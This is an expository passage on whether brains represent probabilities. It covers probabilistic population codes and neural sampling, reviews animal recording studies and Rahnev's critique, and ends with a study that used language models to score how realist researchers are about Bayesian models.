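In a probabilistic population code, which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006, the activity of a group of neurons determines a whole probability distribution. Each neuron responds most to a particular value, and each spike (electrical pulse) it fires counts as a vote for that value. In one simple version, the mean of the distribution is the average of the votes, and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes. The table shows an example with three neurons for each sense.

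| Height the neuron prefers | Spikes from vision | Spikes from touch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 50 mm | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 60 mm | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total spikes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Mean of the distribution | 50 mm | 44 mm | 48.8 mm |

Vision produces four times as many spikes as touch, so its variance is a quarter as large and its standard deviation half as large. The formula for combining cues therefore gives the visual estimate of 50 mm a weight of 0.8 and the touch estimate of 44 mm a weight of 0.2, for a combined estimate of 48.8 mm. Another group of neurons can reach the same answer by adding the spikes, without computing weights, because the more reliable sense contributes more spikes. This works only if the neurons' random variation has roughly the right statistical form.

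The rival proposal is that neural activity consists of samples. At each moment, a neuron's activity represents one possible value of something in the world, and over time these values are distributed according to the posterior. The logic is the same as in psychological sampling, except that the samples are moments of neural activity rather than thoughts. If this is right, greater uncertainty should make neural activity more variable, whereas in the simple population code it reduces the total number of spikes.

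### What recordings show

In 2012 Christopher Fetsch and colleagues trained monkeys to judge their direction of movement using both vision and the felt motion of their bodies. The reliability of the visual motion varied randomly from trial to trial, and the monkeys gave vision more weight when it was more reliable. Activity in a brain area that receives both kinds of information predicted those weights, including how they departed modestly from the ideal.

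The brain could produce these results by following a rule such as "rely less on faint images", which needs no representation of uncertainty. Edgar Walker and colleagues tested this more directly in 2020. Two monkeys judged whether a tilted pattern came from a narrow range of angles or a wide one with the same centre. The best cutoff between the two answers depends on how uncertain the monkey is about the angle. The researchers used activity in the visual cortex to estimate the likelihood of each angle on every trial. Even among images with the same contrast, the estimated uncertainty varied, and this variation helped predict the monkeys' choices, which a rule based on contrast alone cannot explain.

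Recordings have also revealed something like a prior. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, reported on mice that had to indicate whether a pattern was on the left or the right. The pattern had an 80% probability of appearing on one side for a while, and then the probabilities switched without warning. The mice used this imbalance to guide their choices. Researchers could estimate a mouse's current expectation from activity in at least 20% to 30% of the brain regions they examined, including early visual areas. But the model that best described these expectations was a fading average of the mouse's recent choices, not ideal inference about when the probabilities had switched. A researcher could therefore be a realist about the mouse's prior without thinking the mouse updates it by Bayes' rule.

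The evidence for neural sampling is less direct. If neural activity consists of samples, it should vary less when an image reduces uncertainty, and activity does usually become less variable when an image appears. But other models of neural circuits also explain this drop. In 2011 Pietro Berkes and colleagues found that activity in the visual cortex of ferrets in darkness resembled their average activity while watching natural scenes, and that the resemblance grew with age. Under the sampling hypothesis, the animals might be sampling from their prior when there is nothing to see.

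Sampling and population codes may not be alternatives. In 2018 Sabyasachi Shivkumar and colleagues proved that, in a standard model of the visual cortex, neurons that sample the features of an image also form a population code for another variable, such as the overall angle of a pattern. An experimenter who decodes only the angle could therefore find a population code in a brain that works by sampling.

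Finding information in neural activity also doesn't prove that the brain uses it. The link with choices in Walker's experiment makes it more likely that the brain does, but a stronger test would be to change the encoded uncertainty without changing the best estimate and see how choices change.

### Suboptimal perception and simple rules

In *The Bayesian brain* (2019), the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev argues that "Bayesian brain" should mean a brain that literally carries out the steps of Bayesian inference, and that no evidence shows that brains do this. Researchers usually support the idea with behaviour that looks optimal, but in a 2018 review Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many perceptual tasks in which behaviour is not optimal. For example, when one of two stimuli is more common, people usually shift their answers towards it too little, much as Edwards's participants revised their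 estimates too little. Rahnev concludes that suboptimal results are at least as common as optimal ones, and adds that a system can behave optimally without using a Bayesian algorithm.

An experiment by Jiwon Yeon and Rahnev tests more directly whether people have a full distribution to work with. People saw a display of circles in four colours and had to pick the most common colour. Sometimes they learned only after the display disappeared that the choice was between just two of the colours. If they had kept the evidence for all four, they could have compared those two. They did worse than this predicts, as if they had kept only the leading colour and guessed when it was not one of the options.

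Suboptimal behaviour is evidence against the claim that perception is ideal, but a person who updates correctly from a wrong prior is suboptimal and still Bayesian. Rescorla points out that some apparent violations also have Bayesian explanations. For instance, when two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although people expect larger objects to be heavier. A Bayesian model that estimates the objects' relative densities predicts this illusion. Counting optimal and suboptimal results therefore cannot settle whether brains represent probabilities. The experiment with coloured circles is more relevant because it tests what information people keep. It suggests that they can lose much of a distribution before they make a decision, even if earlier stages of vision encode one.

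Rahnev also doubts that real brains could do the calculations. A neuron's response to a tilted bar depends on the bar's colour and size, the lighting, the animal's arousal and much else. To calculate the angle exactly, the brain would have to average over every combination of these, which quickly becomes intractable. It would also have to learn which stimuli exist and how neurons respond to each. Realists answer that they claim only approximate inference and implicit encoding. That is reasonable, but a looser approximation is harder to distinguish from a good rule of thumb.

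Rahnev wrote that there was no direct evidence before Walker's experiment appeared. The experiment weakens his claim, but only for uncertainty about simple visual features. No recording has yet shown a brain combining a prior with a likelihood step by step, and there is no comparable evidence for word meanings or causal graphs.

### How researchers describe their own models

Both sides in this debate make claims about what Bayesian researchers believe. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) checked these claims in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* by analysing 6,858 quotations from 210 articles published between 1983 and 2025. Three large language models scored each quotation for realism from 0 to 100, using written definitions and a prompt that the researchers had tested against one expert's scores for 251 quotations.

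About 68% of the quotations scored between 11 and 27. Kucuk and colleagues call this band "weak realist", which is misleading because they define it as treating Bayesian models as tools. Another 18% scored between 73 and 89, where authors treat the models as approximately true descriptions of what happens in the mind or brain. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39.2 and articles on higher cognition averaged 30.4, both below the midpoint. The higher average for perception and movement fits the evidence, which is also strongest for perception.

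Only three articles had all their quotations in one of the seven bands, and almost 60% had quotations in four or more. Some variety is likely with about 33 quotations per article, and an author who is a realist about priors but not about updating should score differently when writing about each, so the spread does not necessarily mean that the authors were confused.

The scoring rules also affect the main result, because they count a sentence that merely describes or applies a model as weakly realist, even if its author has no view about what the model represents. The language models agreed well overall but hardly at all on quotations in the middle of the scale. For example, they gave scores of 23, 64 and 15 to the statement that a model's success "may be interpreted as an optimal adaptation of our perceptual system". The language models might also share biases from their training, and they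 had helped to select the quotations. Kucuk and colleagues used only one expert, so they could not measure how often human readers would disagree. The difference between perception and higher cognition is more secure, because it remained almost the same whichever language model they left out.
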